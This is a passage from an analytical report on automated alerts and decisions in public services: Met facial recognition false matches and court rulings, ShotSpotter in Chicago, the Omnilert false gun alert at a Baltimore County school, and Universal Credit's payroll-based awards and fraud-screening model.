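The harm from a false alert that an officer fails to question depends on what officers do when the person objects. It can be small. According to the Met, officers spoke to the other six people for less than five minutes each and arrested none of them.

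### Who the false alerts affect

Eight of the ten people who triggered false alerts were Black. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Met said this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalances were not statistically significant. The force also relies on National Physical Laboratory tests that, according to a senior Met official, found no statistically significant differences by race or gender.

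Ten cases are certainly few, but they can still be informative. Let b be the share of false alerts that would involve Black people if the software treated everyone equally. Then:

chance of eight or more out of ten = 45b⁸(1 − b)² + 10b⁹(1 − b) + b¹⁰

If b is 30%, the chance is about 0.2%. If b is 50%, it is about 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Met's claim is therefore plausible only if b is around half or more. A value that high is possible, because b depends on who walks past the cameras and who is on the watchlist. In February 2026 the Green politician Zoë Garbett published research showing that more than half of deployments were in areas with an above-average share of Black residents, according to the London Assembly's *New report Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026).

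If the Met is right, Black Londoners get most of the false alerts because of where the police put the cameras and whom they look for, not because the software recognises them less well. It would still be unclear whether those policing choices are fair. The system wrongly flagged very few people compared with the three million faces it scanned, and a few more years of data should show whether the pattern holds.

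### The stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people away from violence, walked past the cameras near London Bridge station. The software matched him with his brother, who was wanted by the courts for breaching bail and was accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list, but questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone and they looked up his brother's record. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, which dates the stop a year later than the court does, reports that it lasted almost 30 minutes and that he showed several identity documents.

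The officers doubted the match, but this made too little difference. Because of the alert, Thompson had to keep trying to prove that he was somebody else until they were satisfied. This differs from ordinary automation bias, in which people simply believe the software.

Under English law, police may ask anyone questions, but a person does not have to answer unless the officer has reasonable suspicion of an offence. Yeung and Li argue that an alert does not amount to reasonable suspicion, because the match may be wrong. Officers should therefore treat the person they approach as free not to cooperate. The Met's current policy comes close to this, since it tells officers to make further enquiries before they arrest, search or detain anyone. ICE officials, by contrast, have reportedly treated a match as definitive.

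The argument from error was stronger when most of the people officers stopped had been wrongly matched. A police lawyer could now argue that a match that is right 99.5% of the time should justify suspicion, since officers often act on much weaker evidence. One answer is that a correct match proves only that the person is on the watchlist. They may be there because they are missing, or because a court has ordered them to stay away from a former partner, and neither is evidence that they have committed an offence. Another answer is that officers can often confirm or rule out a match through a short conversation or by looking at a document, so they seldom need to rely on the match alone. The case for detaining someone is stronger if they are wanted on a warrant and refuse to identify themselves, and the policy lets officers act first and check as soon as they can.

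### What the courts have decided

British courts have paid more attention to where the police put the cameras than to what officers do after an alert. In the first big case, Edward Bridges, a privacy campaigner, sued South Wales Police. He initially lost, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of the technology was unlawful. The force's documents left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category, "other persons where intelligence is required", could have included almost anybody. The court also found failings under data protection and equality law.

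But the Court of Appeal did not ban live facial recognition. The software had scanned Bridges's face and deleted the data, and the court considered the effect on him negligible. It did not think that scanning many other people gave this effect more weight. Critics of mass surveillance would object precisely because so many people are scanned.

Fussey and colleagues observe that the ruling missed the discretion involved in confirming a match. The emphasis differs because the judges were worried about officers having too much freedom to follow a hunch, while the researchers were worried about officers using their freedom too little. A clear rule about who goes on the watchlist helps only with the judges' concern.

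Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the second case against the Met. They accepted that the police could use the technology in principle but argued that the policy still let officers use it almost anywhere. On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey rejected the claim. The legal test was whether the policy allowed arbitrary decisions, meaning ones based on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection". They held that it did not, because the policy set out why and where the police could use the cameras and whom they could look for, and required senior officers to weigh the effect on people's rights.

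The rule on crime hotspots shows that this test does not measure how broad a power is. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and ranks them by their crime records. A hexagon can be a hotspot if it is in the top quarter for its police district, so every district has hotspots, however little crime there is. Areas where crime is rising fast can also qualify, and the cameras may stand on approach roads up to about 300 metres away. Together these rules could cover a large part of the city. The judges refused to admit a mathematician's evidence on how large a part, because a broad power is not necessarily an arbitrary one. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) says that the hotspots include some quiet parts of London and exclude some busy ones.

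The ruling left several questions undecided. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, attributes this to how narrowly the claimants argued their case. They did not ask the court to decide whether using the cameras was necessary or proportionate, and they barely developed the argument about race. The judges accepted that the Met might have used the same watchlist in two places, but said this concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful. They also did not rule on the stop at London Bridge, which had happened under an earlier policy. The Met had settled that part of the claim by paying Thompson. By May 2026 he had said he intended to appeal.

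### From vans to lamp-posts

The Met called the judgment a victory for public safety. By then it had made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The legal scholar Gikay (2026) told a government consultation that live facial recognition had proved effective at finding suspects and people wanted by the courts. The arrest figures are good evidence for this, but they don't show how many of those people the police would have found in other ways.

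The Met has already installed permanent cameras in part of Croydon, in south London, and cameras have been fixed to lamp-posts in trials elsewhere. Holgate and Farbey declined to consider what such systems might lead to, because that would have been speculation. Page notes that the policy they approved deals mainly with mobile cameras and will need to be amended.

Parliament may eventually settle some of this. The EU restricts real-time biometric identification by statute, but Britain relies on rules the police write for themselves, according to Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute*. The New Statesman (2026) reports that each force largely decides on its own how to buy and test the technology. A ten-week Home Office consultation on a legal framework ended in February 2026. A new law could define whom the police may look for. The Met's policy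 already allows officers to put people on a hotspot watchlist for immigration offences, as well as for theft, violence and terrorism.

More cameras will also need more officers. In 2024 and 2025 the Met's system produced about one alert for every 1,500 faces. At that rate, a fixed camera that 30,000 people pass in a day would produce about 20 alerts. For each one, somebody has to compare the pictures and reach the person before they walk away. At a boxing match in Cardiff in 2017, two alerts arrived almost together and there were not enough officers to deal with both.

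## Automated gunshot and weapon alarms in American policing

When an American alarm system reports gunfire or a gun, the people who judge the alarm are usually not at the scene, unlike a London officer who receives a face match and can compare the photograph with the person walking past. An employee of the company that runs the system listens to a recording or looks at an image. Police officers who have not heard the recording or seen the image then drive to the scene expecting someone with a gun.

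### From a bang to a police car

ShotSpotter, a system made by the company SoundThinking, listens for gunfire through microphones on rooftops and lamp-posts. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone that picks up a shot half a second after another one is about 170 metres further from the gun. For any two microphones:

difference in distance from the gun = speed of sound × difference in arrival time

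One pair of microphones narrows the source of a shot to a curve on the map, and several pairs narrow it to a point, though echoes from buildings can cause errors. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), written by ShotSpotter employees with a stake in the company, draws on a test in which Pittsburgh police fired real guns. Such a test can show how well the system locates gunshots, but not how often it mistakes fireworks for gunshots.

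Software first estimates whether a sound was gunfire. If that seems likely, a company reviewer listens to the recording and either dismisses it or alerts the police, usually within about a minute. After an alert, dispatchers send a car, even if nobody has called 911. The reviewer can judge only the sound. The officers learn roughly where it came from, but not who fired or whether anyone is hurt. Unlike a face match, the sound can't be checked when they arrive, so they have to look for cartridge cases, witnesses or a victim.

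### What the Inspector General found

Opposition to ShotSpotter in Chicago grew after March 2021, when police killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo in an incident involving the system, according to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024). That August, the Chicago Office of Inspector General published *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), which covered January 2020 to May 2021. Police received 50,176 alerts in that period, or about 97 a day. Officers found evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them, and 1,056 alerts, about 2%, appeared to have led directly to a stop, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*.

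Some of the other 90.9% of alerts may have been real, since someone can fire a gun and drive off before the police arrive, leaving nothing that officers can find in the dark. But officers had to answer every alert as if it were real. Deborah Witzburg, the deputy inspector general for public safety, said that a force sending officers into potentially dangerous situations "with little information" should be able to show the benefit, according to WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime*.

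The review also found that frequent alerts had changed how some officers saw and treated people in the areas concerned. For example, an officer might count a street's history of alerts as an extra reason to stop or search someone there. That history is weak evidence against any one person. It is also misleading, because a street without microphones has no alerts however much shooting there is, and according to The Hill the city had placed the system mainly in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. More accurate microphones would not stop officers from treating a whole neighbourhood as suspicious. In *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, the legal scholar Joh (2022) uses Chicago to argue that debates about police technology focus too much on fixing its errors and overlook how it changes police behaviour.

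SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that the Inspector General audited how the police used ShotSpotter, not whether it worked, and relied on incomplete data. Both points are fair, and the Inspector General had admitted that the records might not allow a well-informed judgement of the system's value. But the police kept those records, and according to the review, quoted in PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*, their "record-keeping practices are obstructing a meaningful analysis". Poor records also cannot show that the alerts were worth answering.

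A better test is to compare alerts with 911 calls about gunfire, since police cannot confirm every call either. The criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues studied alerts and calls in Chicago and Kansas City. In Kansas City, police were 15% more likely to fail to confirm an alert than a call, according to a summary by the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. Alerts there arrived on average 93 seconds before the first call about the same shooting. The Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024) reports that the system helped police respond faster, locate victims and recover evidence, but did not reduce gun crime or increase arrests or convictions for it.

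### Slower help for other callers

Every alert takes up officers' time. If two officers spent 20 minutes on each, 97 alerts a day would use about 65 officer-hours. Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured what happened to people who made Priority 1 calls, the most urgent 911 calls.

Chicago introduced ShotSpotter in different police districts at different times between 2016 and 2022, which made a comparison possible:

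effect = change in districts that got ShotSpotter − change over the same period in districts that did not

The method assumes that response times would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups. That assumption might be wrong if, for example, the city chose districts where violence was already rising. The staggered introduction makes such an error less likely, because the same coincidence would have to happen repeatedly.

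Once a district had ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers to Priority 1 calls, and officers arrived 13% later. Arrests also became less likely. These estimates come from an August 2024 draft of a study that Topper and Ferrazares published in the *Journal of Human Resources* in 2026. Slower policing can also delay medical care because, as Topper notes, ambulance crews must wait for police if a scene is unsafe. Susser calls this displacement, because a quicker response to gunfire makes other people wait.

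When Chicago switched the system off in September 2024, researchers could look for the reverse effect. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that responses to Priority 1 calls became 4.2 minutes faster on average in the police beats that had had sensors. This was roughly twice the improvement elsewhere, so at most about two of those minutes could be due to the shutdown. The company SoundThinking objected in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that this was a simple before-and-after comparison and that it ignored the system's main purpose, finding shootings nobody reports. The first objection is reasonable, because the beats with sensors may have started with slower responses and so had more room to improve. But the result is consistent with the stronger study by Topper and Ferrazares.

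### Lives saved and Chicago's second thoughts

The best evidence for ShotSpotter comes from a November 2026 study of more than 41,000 people shot in Chicago between 2010 and September 2024. Researchers found that victims in areas with the system were less likely to die than those in nearby areas without it. The difference could amount to about 49 fewer deaths a year (Hecke, 2026, *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago*). Since the system costs $9 million a year, that would be about $184,000 for each life saved, which is very cheap for a public safety measure. The researchers cautioned that they could not prove the system had saved these people.

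These findings are consistent with the research on 911 calls. An alert can bring help to a shooting victim while delaying the police response to another caller. The new study counted only people who had been shot, so its estimate leaves out any harm to other callers. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* therefore recommends the system only for police forces with enough staff to answer the extra alerts.

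Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had promised to end the contract, said the city had spent $100 million on "walkie-talkies on a stick". The city later sought proposals from nine companies for a replacement (Hecke, 2026, *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*). Supporters pointed to victims whom police were slow to find. One Sunday in August 2026, officers in a housing complex heard shots but took about five minutes to find the wounded man. Another victim, whose 911 call had cut off, apparently waited 17 minutes for help (Hecke, 2026, *17-minute search for shooting victim renews questions about mayor's ShotSpotter decision*). An accurate location might well have helped in both cases, but two cases do not establish how often it would.

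Voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum that November, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. Lum (2026) reports in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* that on 18 November the City Council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay.

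### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a company based in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County's public school system introduced it in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024. If an object scores above a threshold, Omnilert's staff look at the images before the alert goes to the school system's safety office. Trained staff there validate or cancel the alert, and only a validated alert is supposed to reach the police as a call for help.

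On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times for most of what followed:

| Time | What happened | Minutes since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | After Omnilert's staff had accepted the detection, the alert went out for review | 0 |
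| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it | 1–2 |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct | 13 |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | 19 |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found only the Doritos bag. He and three friends say in a lawsuit that officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

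The software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and the way the bag reflected light. According to the lawsuit, it put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's reviewers checked the alert first and missed the error, but the next three people to look at it caught the mistake within two minutes. If the process had stopped there, Allen might never have known that the system had flagged him.

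### Why the cancellation did not arrive

School principals had no role in verifying alerts but received both alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the incident, found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the text announcing the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal tried to contact the safety staff but did not notice the cancellation until after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

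The principal's mistake is understandable, since someone who sees what looks like a gun on a school bench and cannot reach the safety office has a strong reason to call for help. But the alert was already 13 minutes old, so someone should have asked what the reviewers had decided. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert, and the officer passed it on. The screenshot would not have shown that the alert had since been withdrawn.

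The police had information that could have stopped the response. Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them from the county police department, and the facilitator who helped to cancel it worked with the same department. The officers who drove to the school were nevertheless looking for a "suspicious person with a weapon". By then, a disputed reading of one image had become an ordinary report of an armed person, with no mention of the software's score or the reviewers' rejection of the reading.

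Seventeen minutes passed between the cancellation and the arrival of the first officer, so lack of time does not explain this failure. The reviewers had judged quickly and well, but nobody had made sure that their decision reached the principal, the precinct and the officers in the car.

### Inquiry, retraining and a lawsuit

The education inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce 400 alerts, fewer than four of which would need the police. Some of the alerts that didn't require police notification still concerned replica weapons or other objects worth checking, so the lawsuit's description of more than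 99% of the alerts as false positives is an overstatement.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not consider a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagrees with that finding. Software that ignores race can still make more mistakes with one group, and finding out whether Omnilert's does would require comparing its false alerts across groups of students. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no audit of the software can answer.

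The inspector general recommended that the schools review how many people receive alerts, have staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district agreed and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. It had also claimed to have trained them before the system started, but could not produce attendance records. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the further finding that the schools lose control of the notifications once the police are involved, which training would not fix.

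Sending alerts to fewer people should reduce police calls about cancelled alerts. If each of 15 recipients has a one in a thousand chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, about 15 in every thousand cancelled alerts would still lead to a call. With three recipients, about three in every thousand would.

Allen and his friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order against using such systems until the county has proper procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations. They allege that school officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district did have a protocol, which its reviewers followed, so the stronger part of the case is that the protocol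 did not cover what happened after a cancellation. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

School and company officials said at the time that the technology had worked as intended, because it had detected a possible gun and sent the image to people for review. Raising the alert threshold would be a poor remedy. If the score really was 90%, only a threshold above that would have prevented the alert, and the software would then miss more real guns. Omnilert already faces a lawsuit over a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, in which a student killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. A student injured in the shooting alleges that the system failed to detect the gun.

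### When the alarm outruns the check

An agency can hold an alarm until someone has checked it, or send it out at once and correct it later. ShotSpotter holds alarms for its reviewers, so the sounds they reject never reach the police, but alerts about real shootings are delayed by the review. In Baltimore County, alarms waited for Omnilert's review but not for the county's own, so the principal received the picture before the safety office had decided what it showed. Street officers in Romford likewise received face matches while their colleagues in the van were still discussing them.

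Sending an alarm immediately is defensible when a gun may be involved, because a two-minute delay could lead to deaths and a principal may need to lock the doors. But a human check after the alarm protects people only if its result arrives as fast as the alarm did and reaches everyone who might act on it, including those who heard of the alarm second-hand. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that they tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. It also proposes that nobody be able to override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree.

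These measures would not require anyone to judge an image better or faster. With them in place, the principal could still have missed the text message and called the school's police officer at 7:17, but the dispatcher would have found that the alarm had been cancelled 11 minutes earlier.

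## Universal Credit and live payroll data in Britain

Universal Credit is Britain's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. About 6.3 million families receive it at any one time, according to the IFS's *Universal credit review* (2026). A computer calculates each family's monthly payment, largely from figures that employers send to the tax authority. Unlike the reviewers in Baltimore County, who could cancel a false alarm, the officials who run Universal Credit could not override one kind of absurd payment, because the data behind it were accurate and the regulations required them to use those data.

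### From payroll to payment

Employers must report what they pay each worker to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, on or before payday. All employers have routinely used this system, called Real Time Information, since October 2013, and a single record can have nearly 200 fields, according to the privacy campaign group medConfidential (2020). HMRC passes the earnings to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit. Under DWP guidance, staff should base the benefit calculation on the date and amount the employer reported.

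Each claimant has a monthly assessment period, which usually starts on the day of the month when they first claimed. DWP pays them within seven days of the end of the period. The computer adds up a standard allowance and any amounts for children, housing, disability or caring, then makes a deduction for earnings. Claimants who have children, or whose health limits their ability to work, can first earn a fixed sum, the work allowance, without losing any benefit. For them, at the rates in force from April 2020 and ignoring any other income:

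award = maximum amount − 63% × (earnings − work allowance)

The work allowance was £292 a month for claimants who got help with housing costs and £512 for those who did not.

The regulations give officials little discretion. If HMRC sends no report for a period, the claimant's earnings count as nil. An official can disregard the payroll figures if they are wrong, if a report has probably gone missing, or if the employer's data are unlikely to be accurate or timely. The official then uses other evidence and may count a payment in a later period. Until November 2020, officials could not do this when the employer had reported the wages correctly.

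### Two wages in one period

Suppose a parent earns £800 a month, gets help with housing costs and has a maximum award of £1,000. The wage is due on the last day of each month, the day each assessment period begins. Since 31 May 2020 was a Sunday, the employer paid May's wage on Friday 29 May. The period from 30 April to 30 May therefore contained two wages, and the period from 31 May to 29 June contained none.

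| | One wage in each period | Payday moved |
|---|---|---|
| First period: wages counted | £800 | £1,600 |
| First period: award | £680 | £176 |
| Second period: wages counted | £800 | £0 |
| Second period: award | £680 | £1,000 |
| Both awards together | £1,360 | £1,176 |

The first award falls by £504 and the second rises by £320, so the parent loses £184. This is 63% of the £292 work allowance, which the parent can use only once against the double wage and cannot use in the empty period because there are no earnings. In 2018, someone with these dates would have had four periods without a wage. Four such pairs of periods in a year would reduce the parent's awards by £736, from £8,160 to £7,424, with no change in job or salary.

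The uneven payments also cause trouble before any yearly loss is apparent. The £176 arrives in early June and the next wage on 30 June, so for most of June the parent has £976 to live on instead of £1,480.

### The women who sued

Four working mothers brought the case decided by the Court of Appeal as *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month. She claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work, because the jobcentre told her to complete the application there and then. Her awards later varied between about £480 and more than £900. She told the court that she was losing £500 a year, which is close to the £484 total for four losses at the £192 allowance the court used for 2018.

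Claire Woods, who worked in a council's legal department, received £64 for one period and over £1,000 for several others. She went to food banks and turned down a promotion. She also stopped looking for the health service job she needed for her intended career, because the health service also pays staff at the end of the month. Her sister, whose assessment period began on the 15th, did not have this problem. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent.

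The women had no practical way to contest the calculation. Disputing the payroll data was useless because the data were correct. Two asked their employers for a different payday, but both employers refused. Woods closed her claim and made a new one, but a rule linking claims made within six months gave her the same dates. Nobody at the jobcentre had warned any of them that the day they claimed could affect how much they received.

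DWP did make exceptions for a related problem. In months with no recorded wage, some claimants would have come under the benefit cap, a limit on total benefits that does not apply to people who earn enough. When claimants raised this, the department arranged for the cap not to apply, according to a solicitor at the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the charity that represented three of the women. But staff had no way to make an exception for the original problem.

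### What a correction would cost

DWP's barrister accepted that the effect was arbitrary and served no policy. The department argued that a system for millions of people needs simple rules that a computer can apply without an official studying each case. By September 2018 it had spent £1.3 billion on the software and expected to spend another £1 billion. One senior official said that a new calculator would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds more, while another put the minimum at about £7.35 million. Because these estimates were so far apart, the judges had little reason to believe that a narrow correction was unaffordable.

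The alternative was to correct awards by hand, which DWP said would take an hour and a half per claimant and carry a higher risk of error. Perhaps 85,000 people were affected, so correcting one award for each would take 127,500 hours, or a year's work for about 80 full-time staff working 1,600 hours each. Staff would have to start again whenever a claimant changed jobs. This would be a real burden, but a modest one compared with the cost of the software.

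The lower court had ruled in January 2019 that the regulations already allowed an adjustment, because their wording was only that earnings are "based on" the amounts received. The Court of Appeal disagreed, with some reluctance. It reasoned that if officials had to decide which month a payment belonged to, they would have to do the same for bonuses, commission and builders' lump sums, whereas the regulations were meant to produce a calculation that a computer could do. The aim of automation thus influenced the court's interpretation of the law. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, describes the case as a collision between automated processes and the realities of claimants' lives.

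The women won on a different ground. Lady Justice Rose, who wrote the main judgment, held that the failure to add an exception was irrational, which claimants very rarely prove. The harm was severe, and tens of thousands of people could not avoid it. It also discouraged work, which the benefit was supposed to encourage. It was predictable, because anyone can look up which paydays will fall on a weekend. DWP had amended the regulations many times before without, in her words, "fatally upsetting the computer". She did not accept that programmers could not make it recognise two similar wages and move the second.

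The department could not show that ministers had considered this problem and decided to accept it. In January 2012 the responsible minister had favoured letting people with monthly wages choose an assessment period that suited their payday, but the department dropped the idea after further work. A DWP witness also assumed that employers would report the contractual payday even when they paid early. The software depended on this practice, but its designers did not control it. HMRC's guidance was to do this, and some of the women would never have had the problem if their employers had followed it.

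### After the judgment

New regulations took effect on 16 November 2020, according to a DWP memo to decision-makers. CPAG explains that they let DWP move one of the two wages to the period in which the claimant would have received it if the payday had not shifted. The government's guidance *Universal Credit and earnings* now says DWP will usually make this adjustment automatically, although the department once said it would mean rebuilding the calculator from scratch.

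The first claimants had gone to court in April 2018, so the correction took two years and seven months, while the computer produced each award within a week. Others waited longer. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, the Upper Tribunal (2023) considered a claimant whom DWP had awarded £0.00 for four periods in 2020 because each contained two months' salary. A lower tribunal had held that the *Johnson* ruling could not help the claimant. The Upper Tribunal judge set all four decisions aside as unlawful and told DWP to decide again.

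Uneven awards can still be lawful after *Johnson*, which Lord Justice Underhill stressed was decided on its own circumstances. Someone paid every four weeks still has two paydays in one assessment period once a year, and DWP guidance warns staff that this can reduce the award to nil. This pattern is less harmful than the one in *Johnson*, however. The 13 wages leave none of the 12 periods empty, so the claimant uses the work allowance every month. Unless the award falls to nil, the yearly total is the same as if the wages had been spread evenly, and the claimant's difficulty is getting through one month on a smaller award.

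### The case for automation

The same mechanism can help a claimant whose circumstances really do change. If the parent in the example lost the £800 job, the award would rise from £680 to £1,000 after a period without wages, and the parent would not have to fill in an earnings form. DWP told the court that automation also saves administrative costs, leaving more money for benefits, and that taking earnings directly from payroll makes them harder to misreport. In *Johnson*, however, the software treated a wage that came two days early like a lost job followed by a new one.

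Overpayments also fell, from a peak of 14.7% of Universal Credit spending in 2021–22 to 8.5% in the year ending 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Universal Credit used payroll data throughout that period, so the data alone cannot explain the fall. DWP credits stronger controls, including reviews in which staff recheck existing claims.

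Averaging earnings over several months would have smoothed the women's awards but delayed help for people who lost work. Averaging can also badly misstate what someone earned in a given period, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. The court's solution kept monthly figures and moved only the misplaced wage.

### A model that screens requests for advances

New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for a repayable advance in the meantime. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. After DWP let people apply online, the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in 18 months. Since 2021, a machine learning model trained on the outcomes of earlier requests has estimated the probability that each new request is fraudulent.

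DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of how the tool works, says that the tool refers high-risk requests in real time to an official, who decides whether to pay. The official does not see the risk score or know that the model made the referral. Some referrals are controls, which include requests that the model rated low-risk. This design guards against automation bias better than telling people to ignore a score they can see, as the police did in London. However, officials who do not know why a request was referred cannot notice when the model keeps making the same mistake, or tell claimants why the model picked them.

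Officials make every decision to refuse a request, but no official decides most applicants' requests. DWP says that a human always makes the decision, yet its own documents refer to requests "approved automatically". Automatic approval rarely harms an honest applicant, whatever its status under the law on automated decisions. But the model also selects, without an official, whose money must wait for a check. The median delay for flagged requests that officials approved was one day, though this does not show how long the slowest cases took, and even one day may be a long time for someone who has no money for food.

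DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged requests from different groups and how often officials then refused the flagged requests. In each row below, a figure of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Share of flags that officials upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
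| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the clearest sign of a fault, because the model flagged them far more often and was right less often when it did. (For people over 65 the ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.) A flag on a foreign national was about as likely to be upheld as one on a British national, so on one view of fairness the model treated them alike. Foreign nationals who had done nothing wrong still bore more of its mistakes. If R is a group's figure in the third column, C its figure in the fourth, and p the share of flags that officials upheld in the comparison group, then:

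relative frequency of wrong flags = R × (1 − Cp) / (1 − p)

If p were 20%, foreign applicants would be wrongly flagged 2.3 times as often as British ones, and people aged 55 to 65 would be wrongly flagged 3.1 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. The 20% is an assumption, because DWP published only the ratios. The assessment also counts a flag as correct whenever an official refused the request, so any mistakes officials make about some kinds of applicant would make the model look more accurate than it is.

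DWP concluded that there was little cause for concern about discrimination, but promised to retrain the model. It could not test for differences by race or sex because too few flagged applicants had answered the optional equality questions. Amnesty International said the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, 2026). The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the treatment of foreign nationals and closed the matter without further action in August 2026 (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

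By DWP's measure, the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random checks, but most of the people it flags are probably honest. The department estimates that it lost at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advanced, or 7.5%, to fraud and error. If a similar share of all requests was fraudulent, the share among flagged requests would be three times as high, or about 22%.

The savings have been small. The department's most senior official told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Reviews of existing claims had saved £581 million since 2022, according to Beyond the Vote. Schofield credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud than the model. DWP has not said what the model cost.

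### Reviews and bank data in 2026

DWP is now testing AI to choose which existing claims staff should review, and says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, the department had said in a parliamentary answer that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both statements can be true if a review is not an investigation, though a claimant who has to prove that their claim is correct may not see much difference.

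The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 also lets DWP require banks to supply data to help check whether people qualify for Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance. The checks may extend to some linked accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Bank Account Checks Could Reach Pensioners' and Claimants' Linked Accounts* (2026). On 2 November 2026 the department confirmed, in another answer titled *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it had issued the first notice to a bank. It is starting with a few institutions but expects eventually to cover nearly everyone who receives these benefits. It would not name the bank, because details might help fraudsters avoid the checks.

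Unlike payroll data, bank records could reveal savings that a claimant has hidden. They could also mislead, as Johnson's wages did. If a claimant holds an elderly parent's savings in an account in the claimant's own name, the bank will report the balance correctly, and an official will have to find out whose money it is. The official can do that only if the rules allow the claimant's explanation to count and the department asks for it before it stops a payment.

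## Robodebt in Australia

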